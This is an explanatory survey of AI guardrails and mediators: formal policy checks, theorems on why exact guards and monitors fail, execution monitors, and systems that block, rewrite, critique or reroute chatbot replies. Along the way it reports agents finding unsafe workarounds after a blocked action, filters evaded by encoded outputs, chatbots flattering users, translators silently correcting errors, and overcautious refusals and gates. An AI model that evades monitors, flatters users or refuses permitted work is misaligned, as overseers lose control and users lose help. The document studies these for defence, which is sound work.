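A solver can reason only about what the translation includes. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who claims to be allowed to submit homework late "because I have a fake doctor's note". The check may find this valid if the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine. The service ignores text unrelated to the policy, works only in US English and needs the complete reply before it can start. It does not block replies, so the application must decide what to do with a finding.

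Much therefore depends on whoever sets up the variables. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* calls the plain-language description attached to each variable the most important factor in translation accuracy. The wording of the rule matters too. *interwhen* (2026), a framework that turns policies into checking programs, can handle a rule such as refunding a cancelled order only to the original payment method. The paper describes "respond as soon as possible" as much harder to check reliably. For some policies, no check of the output can determine whether the policy was followed.

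More worryingly, translators tend to correct mistakes as they translate. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 12,784 steps taken from correct mathematical solutions. A language model altered each step slightly to make it false. Eight systems then translated both versions into Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, and an automatic prover tried to prove or refute each translation. If it proved the translation of a false step, the translator had "silently corrected" the error.

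One false step was that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). A translator called Kimina declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5. Anything follows from an impossible premise, so the false step became provable. All four translators trained specially for this work silently corrected errors at high rates, and the one best at translating correct steps had the highest rate overall. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so much less often. Cornish and colleagues think the specialised training causes this, because it rewards translations that lead to working proofs.

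*LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into logic as they write them, and its errors show the same lopsided pattern. Experts judged that it had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps (about 2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect ones (about 19%). This is a problem for a mediator meant to catch incorrect steps.

One way to test a translation without an answer key is to translate it back. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett turn a statement into logic, the logic into English, and that English into logic again, then check whether the two formal versions are equivalent. They tried this on statutes, including the Texas Transportation Code. A disagreement shows that a step went wrong and helps locate it. Agreement is weaker evidence, because if the first translation silently corrects an error in the original statement,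 the English made from it will include the correction and the two formal versions will still match.

Sometimes the rule itself is ambiguous. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) finds that repeated translation exposes such ambiguity in requirements for medical-device software. If several careful translations of one requirement differ, the people who have to follow it may well read it differently too.

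### Machine-checked proofs about code

Program code is already in a formal language, so a mediator can check claims about it without first interpreting an English sentence. A model writes a proof that a program, either its own or an existing one, has some property. A proof checker then tests every step and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this suits language models well, because a model that makes up a step only has to try again. The checker is a small program that people have verified separately, and it works the same way no matter how unreliable the model is.

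The largest example so far is a project by Anthropic and its partner Theorem. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The project started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library random inputs to see whether it crashes. A fuzz test can try only some inputs, but Claude had to prove that the test program would exit normally on every input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) adds that the proofs cover 239 of these test programs, that the proof checker Rocq verified the proofs, and that the work took a few weeks.

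The Russian technology site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that the proofs total about 180 million lines. That is too much text for anyone to review, but a proof checker removes the need to. OpenNET also reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. When a library needed a fix, the proof applies only to the fixed version, not to the unpatched copies that people already have installed.

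The proofs are also limited in that they treat each program as running in a single thread, with a fixed amount of memory, on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. Because the proofs are about compiled code, a faulty compiler can't undermine them, but they don't cover the same library compiled for another kind of chip, which is a different program. Leip (2026) notes in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that x86 processors are far more common in real deployments than RISC-V and harder to model. Leip's team published what it believes is the first such proof for a complete x86 Linux program eight days after Anthropic's announcement.

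A larger limitation of these proofs is that code can run without crashing and still give wrong results. A library that calculates the wrong interest on every loan can satisfy all of them. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that logic bugs break a program's implicit rules and rarely cause failures that automated tools detect. Ruling them out requires a written statement of what the program should do. Where one exists, a model can sometimes prove that the code meets it. OpenNET reports that Claude did this for the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression method, using the published standard.

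Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that writing such statements is now the bottleneck. A checker confirms that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that the definitions match the real program or that the theorem is the one people wanted. In one test they cite, Claude had to write a formal model of etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several machines. Claude returned essentially the model printed in a well-known paper on the underlying method, which passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. In another study they cite, Lean accepted 89.5% of an agent's translations of graduate-level mathematics as well formed, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original.

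The strongest results avoid this problem by using statements that people wrote. Anthropic and Theorem used existing fuzz tests. When Anthropic had a team of Claude agents write a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Lean checked the proof, and a separate program confirmed that the theorem matched the statement already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Few companies have a comparable formal version of their refund policies, so someone who knows the policy has to check the formulas.

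## What no check of an output can decide

Even when a policy is clear and correctly translated into logic, there may be no program that can apply it without error. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows when this happens. Its theorems concern the demanding goal of blocking everything the policy forbids and nothing else.

### When an exact guard exists

The main theorem uses five terms.

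- A policy is a set of strings, the forbidden outputs. A string is any finite sequence of characters, and every string outside the set is permitted.
- A generator is a program that turns a prompt and a random seed into an output. It is full if every string is its output for some prompt and seed.
- A guard is a program that reads a prompt and an output, always finishes, and either blocks the output or passes it.
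- A guard is exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one, so it has no misses and no false positives.
- A policy is decidable if some program can take any string and always finish with the right answer to whether the policy forbids it.

Amer and colleagues prove that, for a full generator, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable. One direction is easy, because if a program can decide whether a string is forbidden, a guard can run it on each output and block only the forbidden ones.

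For the other direction, suppose someone has an exact guard. This procedure then decides whether any string w is forbidden:

1. Run the generator on every pair of prompt and seed, in a fixed order, until one pair produces w. Because the generator is full, the search always ends.
2. Give the guard that prompt and w.
3. If the guard blocks w, it is forbidden. If the guard passes w, it is permitted.

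The search might take longer than the age of the universe, but decidability only requires that it end. The proof doesn't depend on how the guard works, so the same limit applies to a guard that is itself a language model.

If the policy is undecidable, every guard gives the wrong verdict on infinitely many strings. If a guard were wrong on only finitely many, adding a list of those strings with the right verdicts would produce a program that decides the policy, and no such program exists. A guard that misses no violations must therefore block infinitely many permitted outputs. Any guard that makes random choices is also wrong at least half the time on some output.

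### Three policies

The simplest policy forbids any output that contains a phrase from a fixed list. A program can find every listed phrase by reading the output once, so the policy is decidable and an exact guard exists. The rule can also use a little context, such as forbidding a word unless a particular second word comes right after it. The guard enforces the list exactly, but the list may not match what its author wanted to forbid, as with the student who asks about mustard gas in the First World War.

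A second policy forbids any program that would delete a file when run. For any program M, a programmer can write a second program that runs M in a sealed simulation, where M cannot touch real files, and deletes a real file if and only if M finishes. A guard that always classified such programs correctly could therefore be used to determine whether any given program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this. If such a test existed, a programmer could write a program that ran the test on its own code and then did the opposite of what the test predicted.

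The theorem rules out a guard that judges all programs correctly, but many programs are still easy to judge, and it is possible to prove things about particular ones. Claude's proofs for 123 software libraries, for example, each concern a particular piece of code. Running the program first doesn't get around the theorem. If the program deletes a file, the observer has an answer, but if it has deleted nothing after a year, it may still do so later. Adding a time limit makes the policy decidable. A guard can enforce a rule against programs that delete a file within their first million steps by running each program for a million steps in isolation.

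A third policy forbids false statements of arithmetic, meaning statements about whole numbers that use addition, multiplication and phrases such as "for every number". Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, from 1931, implies that no program can list all the true statements of this kind without including a false one. If there were an exact guard, a program could make such a list by going through every statement and keeping those the guard passes, so there is no exact guard. This policy is harder to enforce than the one on deleting files, because no program can list all the false statements either. If statements use addition but not multiplication, a program can decide whether each one is true.

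Building a model that never produces a forbidden output leads to a problem similar to the guard's. A model that states only true arithmetic must leave out infinitely many true statements, and a model that writes only programs that never delete a file must leave out infinitely many harmless ones.

Amer and colleagues extend the argument to messages judged by what they lead a recipient to do. Their theorem assumes a recipient who carries out any program encoded in a message exactly, with unlimited time and memory. People don't do this, so the theorem cannot show whether a guard could recognise every manipulative message.

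### Stopping the action instead of judging the text

An execution monitor is a program that sees each action a running process is about to take and can stop the process first. Its policy is a set of forbidden sequences of actions, and once a sequence is forbidden, so is every continuation of it. An exact monitor stops a process whenever the next action would make the sequence forbidden, and at no other time. Amer and colleagues prove that an exact monitor exists if and only if a program can decide whether any given finite sequence is forbidden.

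This condition is much easier to meet for deleting files. A guard has to determine from a program's text whether the program will ever delete a file, but a monitor only has to detect that the next action is a deletion. With the program that runs M and then deletes a file, the monitor can let M run without predicting whether it will finish. If M finishes, the monitor stops the deletion, and if it doesn't, the program never reaches the deletion.

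This works only if someone has listed the forbidden actions and the monitor sees every action and can stop each one. *Science of Security Historical Perspective*, a set of lecture slides, adds that the monitor must be protected from tampering.

Even then, some rules cannot be enforced. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) showed that monitors of this kind can enforce only rules whose violation happens at a definite point and cannot be undone by anything later. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives an example of a rule they cannot enforce on AI agents, that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. After a payment goes out, the confirmation could still come at any later time, so the rule is never definitely broken. Blocking the payment would also stop payments that the agent would have confirmed.

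Ray also describes an assistant with three rules. It may not transfer more than a set amount to any recipient in a day, send anything after the user revokes its access, or email personal data to anyone not on an approved list. A monitor can enforce the first two rules exactly, with a running total, a trusted clock and a record of the revocation. For the third, it can check the recipient against the list, but it must rely on a fallible judge to tell whether the email contains personal data.

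Amer and colleagues prove a general version of this last difficulty. If delivering a string is what violates the policy, and the policy on strings is undecidable, no monitor can enforce it exactly. A program can do harm through an ordinary operation, such as writing a file, if the contents are harmful. However, if the file's recipient then attempts an action on the forbidden list, a monitor on the recipient's side can still stop that action.

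Exact enforcement also covers only the actions on the list. An agent that cannot delete a file may be able to overwrite it with nothing. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents do find other unsafe routes after a direct violation is blocked. Longer lists introduce errors. The benchmark policy in *Tether* (2026), a system for monitoring agents, has 24 rules along with many allowlists and exemptions. To check such a policy, a language model tries either to write a machine-checked proof that actions allowed by the rules can never lead to a given bad state, or to find a sequence of allowed actions that does. No such method can always succeed if the rules can be complex enough. Ray proves that for some rule languages no program can always determine whether a set of rules will ever block anything, although a simpler language that covers spending caps and revoked access avoids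 the problem.

### The cost of missing nothing

A guard for an undecidable policy can stop every forbidden output by blocking whatever it cannot confirm is permitted. It then also blocks infinitely many permitted outputs, but the theorem does not distinguish useful outputs from useless ones, so these could all be strings that nobody would ever want. Only measurement can show how much useful material a cautious guard blocks.

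Ray tested 23 judges on 97 ordinary and 35 forbidden instructions to an agent. A statistical method set each judge's threshold to keep the expected miss rate under a chosen limit, assuming that future violations resemble the test ones. At a 10% limit, the judge built on Google's Gemma-2-9B blocked 78% of the ordinary instructions. At 5%, every judge had to block everything. These figures probably overstate how much a judge must block to meet such limits, because each threshold was based on only 17 or 18 forbidden instructions. With so few, the standard form of the method allows no misses among them at a 10% limit and cannot guarantee a 5% limit, however good the judge is.

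Ray also ran an agent through 949 episodes without a gate (a check that can block tool calls), then through the same episodes with each of two gates.

| | No gate | Gate with a 7-billion-parameter judge | Gate with a 3-billion-parameter judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls blocked | None | 12% | 78% |
| Attacks that succeeded | 4.7% | 3.2% | 0.4% |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 24.3% | 18.0% |

The stricter gate stopped nearly all the attacks, but the agent completed about 30% fewer tasks. The lighter gate reduced task completion only slightly, and its effect on attacks was not statistically significant. In a separate comparison of 389 paired runs with and without the stricter gate, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 only with it. Blocking a call changes what the agent does next, so an operator cannot work out a gate's full effect from recordings made without it.

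Amer and colleagues argue that blocking permitted outputs can be dangerous. A research assistant might withhold the hypothesis that leads to a remedy, or a security tool might withhold an unfamiliar way to find a vulnerability. A policy could also suppress criticism that would have exposed its own flaws. They present these as possibilities and report no actual cases. The danger presumably depends on whether people can get the same information elsewhere, which is easier for a chemistry student with a textbook than for a security team that relies on one tool to find flaws.

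### What the theorems leave open

The theorems don't imply a minimum for a guard's average error. For any model, some finite set of strings accounts for more than 99.9% of its usual outputs. A guard that stored the right verdict for each of these strings and blocked everything else would miss no violations and wrongly block fewer than one output in a thousand. Such a guard exists even for an undecidable policy, but someone has to supply the right verdicts, and no single algorithm can do so for every finite set.

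A low average error is less reassuring when some users are attackers, because they choose their prompts to find the guard's mistakes. Amer and colleagues give a lower bound on the expected loss per use that doesn't depend on the guard's error rate on ordinary traffic. It is the probability that the user is an attacker, times the probability that the attacker gets a forbidden output past the guard, times the smallest loss this causes. If one use in 10,000 comes from an attacker, 5% of attacks succeed and each success costs at least $1 million, the expected loss is at least $5 per use.

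The main theorem also assumes that the model can produce every string, but real models have a maximum output length. This leaves finitely many possible outputs, so the forbidden ones form a finite list, which is decidable. An exact guard therefore exists in principle for any deployed model, but nobody could write out the list in practice. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 1,000 tokens has about 10^5000 possible outputs of exactly 1,000 tokens. If the policy is undecidable, no algorithm can take a length limit and produce the right guard for it, though a compact exact guard might still exist for a particular limit. So the theorem undermines a promise of perfect enforcement in general, but it cannot show that any particular product is unreliable.

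Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, had already applied the same reasoning to outputs that describe programs, and they acknowledged the same gap between theory and real computers with limited memory. They then proved a result that does hold for outputs of limited length, under a policy that depends on what the reader can get out of a text. A filter without information about what the reader can decode must permit everything or nothing, because any text might carry forbidden content. This is consistent with the point about finite lists, because here the set of forbidden strings varies with the reader. The result assumes an extreme case, in which the model can apply any reversible transformation to its text and the reader might know how to undo any of them. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating harmful output as a computer security problem, with controls on who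 has access and monitoring of what users do.

### Filters that would take too long to run

Even where an exact filter exists, it may need too much computing to be practical. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) considers prompt filters that run much faster than the primary model, which is realistic because operators want filters to use little computing. The paper proves that for some models there are harmful prompts that no such filter can tell from harmless ones. The proof relies on the cryptographic assumption that some puzzles take a set amount of computing to solve and have no shortcut.

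A second theorem covers filters that read outputs, and it holds even when the filter uses more computation than the model. It applies only where harm is hard to recognise from the text. Ball and colleagues' example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. They acknowledge that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise.

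The main objection is that the proofs use models built for the purpose, whose behaviour the 2025 paper concedes may be contrived. The final version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), replies that an outside body may impose a filter without access to a model's internals, so the filter should work for every model, and one counterexample is enough to show that it doesn't. This is persuasive if a regulator wants a single filter for all models, but a company only needs a filter that works for the model it runs. The theorems also don't cover probes, which use activations that the primary model has already computed. Ball and colleagues themselves conclude that government auditors should have access to models' internals.

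In June 2026 NIST, a US government agency that sets technical standards, made a broader claim. It announced a proof by one of its scientists that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust against adversarial prompts". The proof supports less than this. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), which adapts it from Gödel's theorem, shows that for any checker there is some forbidden prompt for which the checker cannot prove, even though it is true, that every program which outputs the prompt is longer than a certain length. A guard can block a prompt without proving this, as filters for banned phrases do. NIST's advice is sensible with or without the proof. It recommends searching constantly for new attacks, updating guardrails against them, and planning how to limit the damage and recover when one succeeds.

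### Requirements to "never output X"

Whether a system can follow a "never output X" rule depends on how the rule's author defines X. The bank from the earlier examples might write five such rules.

| Rule | Can a check enforce it exactly? |
|---|---|
| Never send a message containing a phrase on this list | Yes, by reading the message |
| Never delete a customer's record | Yes, if a monitor controls every way to delete one |
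| Never transfer more than $5,000 a day to one recipient | Yes, with a running total and a trusted clock |
| Never write a program that would delete a record | Not for programs in general, but yes for deletions within a fixed number of steps |
| Never explain how to commit check fraud | No, unless the bank replaces it with a precise rule that a program can decide |

The last rule is not yet a policy in the theorem's sense, because nobody has said exactly which texts count as an explanation. The bank could replace it with a list of banned phrases and enforce that perfectly, but the list would miss some explanations and block some harmless messages. The bank could also let the assistant send only replies that staff have approved in advance. This rule would be exact too, but the assistant would lose most of its usefulness.

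Where possible, a bank should usually enforce a rule by restricting an agent's actions rather than by checking text, because it can control the command that deletes a record but may not recognise every message that would lead an agent to delete one.

For rules that must remain about meaning, Amer and colleagues recommend stating a tolerated error rate, the use it applies to, the attackers it assumes, and who reviews the mistakes. The bank might require that, on a sample of last month's conversations, the guard miss at most 2% of the replies that its fraud team considers explanations of check fraud, and block at most 0.1% of the rest. It would set a separate limit for tests in which paid attackers have a fixed number of hours, and name someone who can change the rule when customers complain about blocked replies. A regulator could not replace these tests with a program that inspects guards,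 because if a policy forbids infinitely many strings and the model can produce any string, no algorithm can tell from the code of every possible guard whether it misses a forbidden string.

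## Blocking, rewriting and steering the model's replies

A mediator that finds a fault in a draft reply can withhold the reply, correct it, return it to the primary model with an objection, or hand the conversation to another model. It could do any of these with the bank assistant's reply about the unrecognised payment, which gave the right deadline for reporting the payment but also gave a wrong time for the refund and made an unsupported promise of a free card.

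### Withholding a reply

To block a reply, a mediator only has to judge it unacceptable. The customer gets a standard refusal, so she never reads the false claim about the refund, but she doesn't learn the deadline either. If the mediator blocks a good reply by mistake, she loses a useful answer. Blocking can do more harm when someone has just told a chatbot about thoughts of suicide, because a bare refusal may be worse than a mediocre reply. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a less drastic approach, in which the model refuses the unsafe parts of a request and answers the rest cautiously where it can.

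Some systems discard the draft and ask the primary model for another. If the model isn't told what was wrong, it may well repeat the fault. Each retry also gives a faulty reply another chance to get past the mediator. If a mediator misses 5% of faulty replies, its misses are independent, and the model would write four faulty drafts in a row, the chance that one reaches the user is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. The same risk applies to any system that keeps revising until a draft passes, so an operator should limit the number of attempts and decide what happens when they run out.

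### Releasing a reply sentence by sentence

Chatbots usually display a reply while the model is still writing it. A mediator that can only check a complete reply makes the user wait until the model has finished. Buffering is a compromise: the system holds back each sentence until the mediator has checked it. If a model writes 50 tokens a second and the first sentence has 25 tokens, the user waits an extra half second plus the time the check takes.

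The system can't take back a sentence once the user has read it, and a sentence may look harmless until a later one changes its meaning. Stopping a reply partway can also create an error. If the assistant writes that the customer has 13 months to report the payment, and the mediator then blocks a sentence about an exception, the part she has read is misleading even though the full answer was correct.

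*Stream Aligner* (2025) describes a system that corrects a bad sentence instead of stopping at it. A small model reads the question, the text so far and the newest sentence. It rewrites the sentence if necessary and otherwise copies it unchanged, and the primary model continues the reply from the result. This keeps the primary model from building on its mistakes. Without the correction, a model that had wrongly written that refunds take ten days might next advise the customer to borrow money in the meantime. The disadvantage is that the small model has to run once for every sentence.

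### Rewriting the whole reply

*Stream Aligner* builds on an earlier system that rewrites complete replies. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligner*, trained small models to rewrite the answers of larger ones. They collected answers from several open models, and had GPT-4, another language model and human annotators revise them according to written principles. Answers that already followed the principles stayed as they were. The training set had about 50,000 examples, each with a question x, an original answer y₀ and a corrected answer y₁. Training adjusts the rewriter to make this quantity as small as possible on average:

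−log μ(y₁ | y₀, x)

Here μ is the probability that the rewriter assigns to the corrected answer, given the question and the original answer. The formula doesn't depend on the primary model's internals, so one rewriter can serve many models, including those that a company can only rent. Ji and colleagues also found that the rewriter did better if they first trained it to copy answers unchanged.

The tests covered 11 models of the time. According to the abstract, the 7-billion-parameter version improved helpfulness by 68.9% on average, which matches the average gain in empathy and reasoning on two sets of ordinary dialogues. On two sets of safety questions, helpfulness rose by 21.9% and harmlessness by 23.8%.

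The gains were largest where the original answers were worst. Harmlessness on one of the safety sets rose by 70.7% for Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, but by only 4.1% for Llama2-70B-Chat, which had a lot. Llama2-70B-Chat's answers on that set also became 6.6% less helpful. GPT-4's truthfulness score fell by 1.2%, a small loss that suggests a rewriter may have less knowledge than the model it corrects.

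GPT-4's replies improved partly because the rewriter added information to its refusals. Ji and colleagues count this as a benefit, since many of those refusals were overcautious. But such a rewriter might also answer a question that the primary model was right to refuse, so the operator needs to check the rewritten reply too.

*RAIL Guard* (Verma, Prasun and Kumar, 2026) adds this second check. The system scores a reply from 0 to 10 on eight qualities, including safety, privacy, fairness and transparency. If the overall score is below 7, a model rewrites the reply using the scores and comments, and the system scores the new version, for up to three rounds. Verma and colleagues collected 4,276 replies from four models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to questions in fields such as healthcare, law and programming. They then tried three ways to repair the 426 replies that scored below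 7. A separate language model rated the usefulness of the results from 1 to 5. The failing replies averaged 4.70 before repair.

| Method | Passed on all eight qualities | Passed on the five easier to repair | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model tries again without feedback | 49.1% | 79.8% | 4.74 |
| Same model revises with feedback | 60.3% | 86.6% | 4.78 |
| Separate model rewrites with feedback | 96.9% | 96.9% | 3.65 |

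Nearly all of the separate rewriter's replies passed, but rewriting made them 22.3% less useful. Passing means only that a reply met RAIL Guard's own scoring criteria, which the rewriter had instructions to meet. Only 0.9% of all the original replies failed on safety, while 93.0% failed on transparency, which covers practices such as citing sources and admitting limitations. Of the 426 replies that needed repair, 175 answered programming questions.

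The first two rows are a fairer test of feedback than the contrast the paper highlights, between 96.9% and 49.1%, because both rows use the same model. On the qualities that rewriting can easily improve, feedback raised the pass rate modestly, from 79.8% to 86.6%, without making replies less useful.

Revision can also make replies worse. This happened to 21 of the 169 replies that still failed after the original model revised its own replies. A system that revises replies should therefore keep earlier versions and return the best one instead of the latest.

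### Returning a draft with a critique

It helps to have the primary model revise its own reply, because it already has the conversation and its instructions. The critic in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* leaves revision to the primary model, a chatbot that prepares a student for a simulated dispute with two roommates over chores, quiet hours and guests. The chatbot and the critic both run on GPT-4o, with different prompts.

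Suppose a student writes that she doesn't want to dust or vacuum, and the chatbot drafts a reply saying this is completely fair and it's great she knows what she wants. Under the rules of the system's second version, the critic should reject the draft and explain that it praises the student without adding anything. The chatbot then tries again, and might call her preference reasonable but point out that the arrangement will seem fairer if she offers to do another chore. If this draft is sound but could include a more searching question, the critic can issue a warning with a suggestion, which the chatbot has instructions to use. Otherwise the critic approves the draft, and the student receives it without seeing any of the exchange.

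Many of the critic's rules are mechanical. It must reject a message with more than three sentences or more than one question mark, and object if the chatbot tries to finish before discussing all three topics. A simple program could apply the limits on length and questions more reliably than a language model, leaving the critic to judge whether a message has substance.

In the first study of this system, 20 students prepared with the chatbot and 18 with professional human mediators. The critic could only approve or reject messages, and it rejected 2.6% of them. Of the chatbot messages that students received, 36.6% contained affirmation, compared with 18.9% of the human mediators' messages, and students complained that the chatbot was "too positive". A little encouragement is harmless, so the critic could reasonably approve any one of these messages, but a critic that judges one message at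 a time can easily miss that there are too many. Students who used the chatbot also came to rate the disputed issues as slightly more important, while those with human mediators came to rate them as less important, which may have made them more willing to compromise.

For the second study, with 22 new students, the researchers gave the critic stricter rules and the option to warn. It intervened in 22.2% of messages, and affirmation fell to 16.8%. The researchers had also told the chatbot to affirm less and to challenge vague answers, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the critic. They recommend addressing flattery through the chatbot's instructions first and not relying on a filter alone. The students' trust in the chatbot no longer rose by a statistically significant amount, but 22 students are too few to show whether the changes caused this.

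### Steering a long conversation

Flattery is one of several problems that build up over many messages. A chatbot can also drift from its assigned role, or a lonely user can grow attached to it. A mediator can try to correct these problems by giving the primary model hidden advice. Three studies from 2025 tested mediators for long conversations, and all three used language models to play the users the mediator was meant to protect.

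*Prompt Engineering an Informational Chatbot for Education on Mental Health* (Waaler, 2025) describes a GPT-4 chatbot that explains a manual for people with schizophrenia and their carers. Its mediator, the Critical Analysis Filter, uses three GPT-3.5 judges to check each reply. One compares the reply with the cited passage, one looks for claims without a source, and one checks whether the chatbot has taken on another role, such as therapist. If any judge flags a problem, a set of GPT-4 judges reviews the reply and writes out its reasons. Another GPT-4 model edits rejected replies, and the chatbot receives the criticism as a reminder for later in the conversation.

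To test the filter, Waaler talked to the chatbot with the filter off until it began to drift towards giving advice on diet, social skills or activism. Other chatbots then took over as users and tried to draw it further. From each of these three openings, they held three conversations of four replies with the filter on and three with it off. Three people from a university computer science department scored every reply from 0 to 4. With the filter on, 29 of 36 replies scored at least 3, compared with 3 of 36 with it off. If a score of 2 also counts as acceptable, the figures are 30 and 8.

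The filter clearly changed the chatbot's behaviour, but the scoring favours it. A reply with unsupported advice gets full marks if it says that the advice isn't in the manual and encourages the user to check it elsewhere, so the filter can raise the score by adding a disclaimer without changing the advice. Five of the nine filtered conversations still included a reply that scored 0. The chatbot recovered in three of them, but in the other two the bad reply was the last one. The filter also objected to the answers to 2 of 10 ordinary questions, and most of the raters agreed with it both times. The study did not separate the effect of the hidden reminders from that of the edits, so it's unclear whether the reminders helped.

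*EmoAgent* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a mediator, EmoGuard, that relies on advice alone. It reads a user's conversation with a fictional character after every three turns. Three components look at the user's emotions, the user's reasoning and the direction of the conversation, and a fourth combines their findings into guidance for the character. This guidance is meant to make the character less harsh without erasing its personality.

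Qiu and colleagues used GPT-4o to simulate patients with depression, who talked to characters on the website Character.AI. Each simulated patient filled in a standard depression questionnaire, scored from 0 to 27, before and after a conversation. A rise of 5 points or more counted as clinically significant. With EmoGuard, the share of conversations with such a rise fell from 9.4% to zero for a domineering chief executive character and from 4.2% to zero for a demon character.

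These results are weak evidence. Earlier, the paper gives rates of 29.2% and 8.3% for the same two characters without EmoGuard, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Those earlier rates come from 24 conversations per character, so 4.2% is a single conversation. The simulated patients may also react more strongly than people do. In another part of the study, their scores for delusional thinking worsened after more than 90% of conversations, which would be extraordinary for real users.

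*AI Chaperones Are (Really) All You Need to Prevent Parasocial Relationships* (Rath, Armstrong and Gorman, 2025) tests a "chaperone" model that detects one-sided emotional attachment to a chatbot. After every message, the chaperone, Claude Opus 4.1, checks the whole conversation five times for such attachment. The test used 30 dialogues of 20 messages each, all written by Claude. In 10 the user became attached, in 10 the chatbot flattered the user without the user becoming attached, and in 10 neither happened.

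| Votes needed to flag | Attachment dialogues flagged | Flattery dialogues flagged | Ordinary dialogues flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| At least three | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| At least one | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Rath and colleagues prefer to require all five votes, because the chaperone can catch a missed case after the next message, whereas a false alarm interrupts a harmless conversation. This reasoning suits harms that develop slowly, but not harms that a single reply can enable, such as by giving someone a recipe for poison.

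A perfect score on 30 dialogues doesn't establish a low error rate. A chaperone that wrongly flagged 14% of harmless conversations would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 20. The dialogues were probably also too easy. Rath and colleagues say that attachment often emerges gradually, yet the chaperone detected it after an average of 2.2 messages. In one case it detected attachment from the user's opening message, which called the chatbot the only source the user still trusted.

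Their results also show how false alarms accumulate. With three votes required, the chaperone flagged only 14 of the 200 messages in the flattery dialogues, but those 14 were spread over six of the ten dialogues. Real conversations with companion chatbots can run to far more than 20 messages, so a mediator that checks every message needs a very low false positive rate per message. The study tested only detection and did not try the proposed responses, ending the conversation or rephrasing the reply, in a live chat.

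### Routing the conversation to another model

A system can temporarily replace the primary model instead of correcting it. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model like GPT-5-thinking, whichever model the user had selected. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and in OpenAI's tests they followed its safety guidelines more consistently. ChatGPT already had a router that chose between fast models and reasoning models, and this change added the sensitivity of the conversation as a criterion.

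Tests began that month. Responding to complaints from users of an older model, GPT-4o, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, wrote that the system might switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He added that switching happened message by message and was temporary. The technology site The Decoder noted that these topics went beyond the acute distress described in the original announcement.

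A router can miss a person who needs help, or switch models for someone who was only discussing a sad film. Even a correct switch can be jarring in the middle of a personal conversation, because the new model may have a different tone. Routing also helps only if the second model handles the situation better than the first, and that advantage can disappear when the first model improves. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an October 2025 update to the default model reduced undesirable responses to people in distress by 65–80%.

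In December 2025, OpenAI removed the automatic router for people on its Free and Go plans. The Decoder reported that this also ended the routing of distressed users on those plans, while Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI made the change partly because it considered its new default model, GPT-5.2 Instant, better at handling distress. Cost probably mattered too, since the router had raised the share of free users who used reasoning models from under 1% to 7%. A safety feature that depends on a general-purpose router can be lost when a company removes the router for other reasons, such as cost.

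Automatic switching later returned in some form. OpenAI's 2026 help page *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* describes a default model that can pass complex requests to a reasoning model, and a setting that turns this off. The page doesn't mention distress and predates OpenAI's GPT-6 models, so it doesn't show whether signs of distress trigger a switch today.

In more recent work, OpenAI gives the primary model extra context instead of replacing it. In May 2026, OpenAI described "safety summaries", short notes about earlier conversations that a separate model writes when it finds signs of suicide, self-harm or violence towards others. ChatGPT can use these notes when a later request would look harmless without them. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and says it uses them only for serious safety concerns.

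In OpenAI's tests of conversations designed to be difficult, the changes improved safe responses across separate conversations by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI gives no starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% of replies or from 60% to 90%. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries.

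### Carrying messages between a user and an agent

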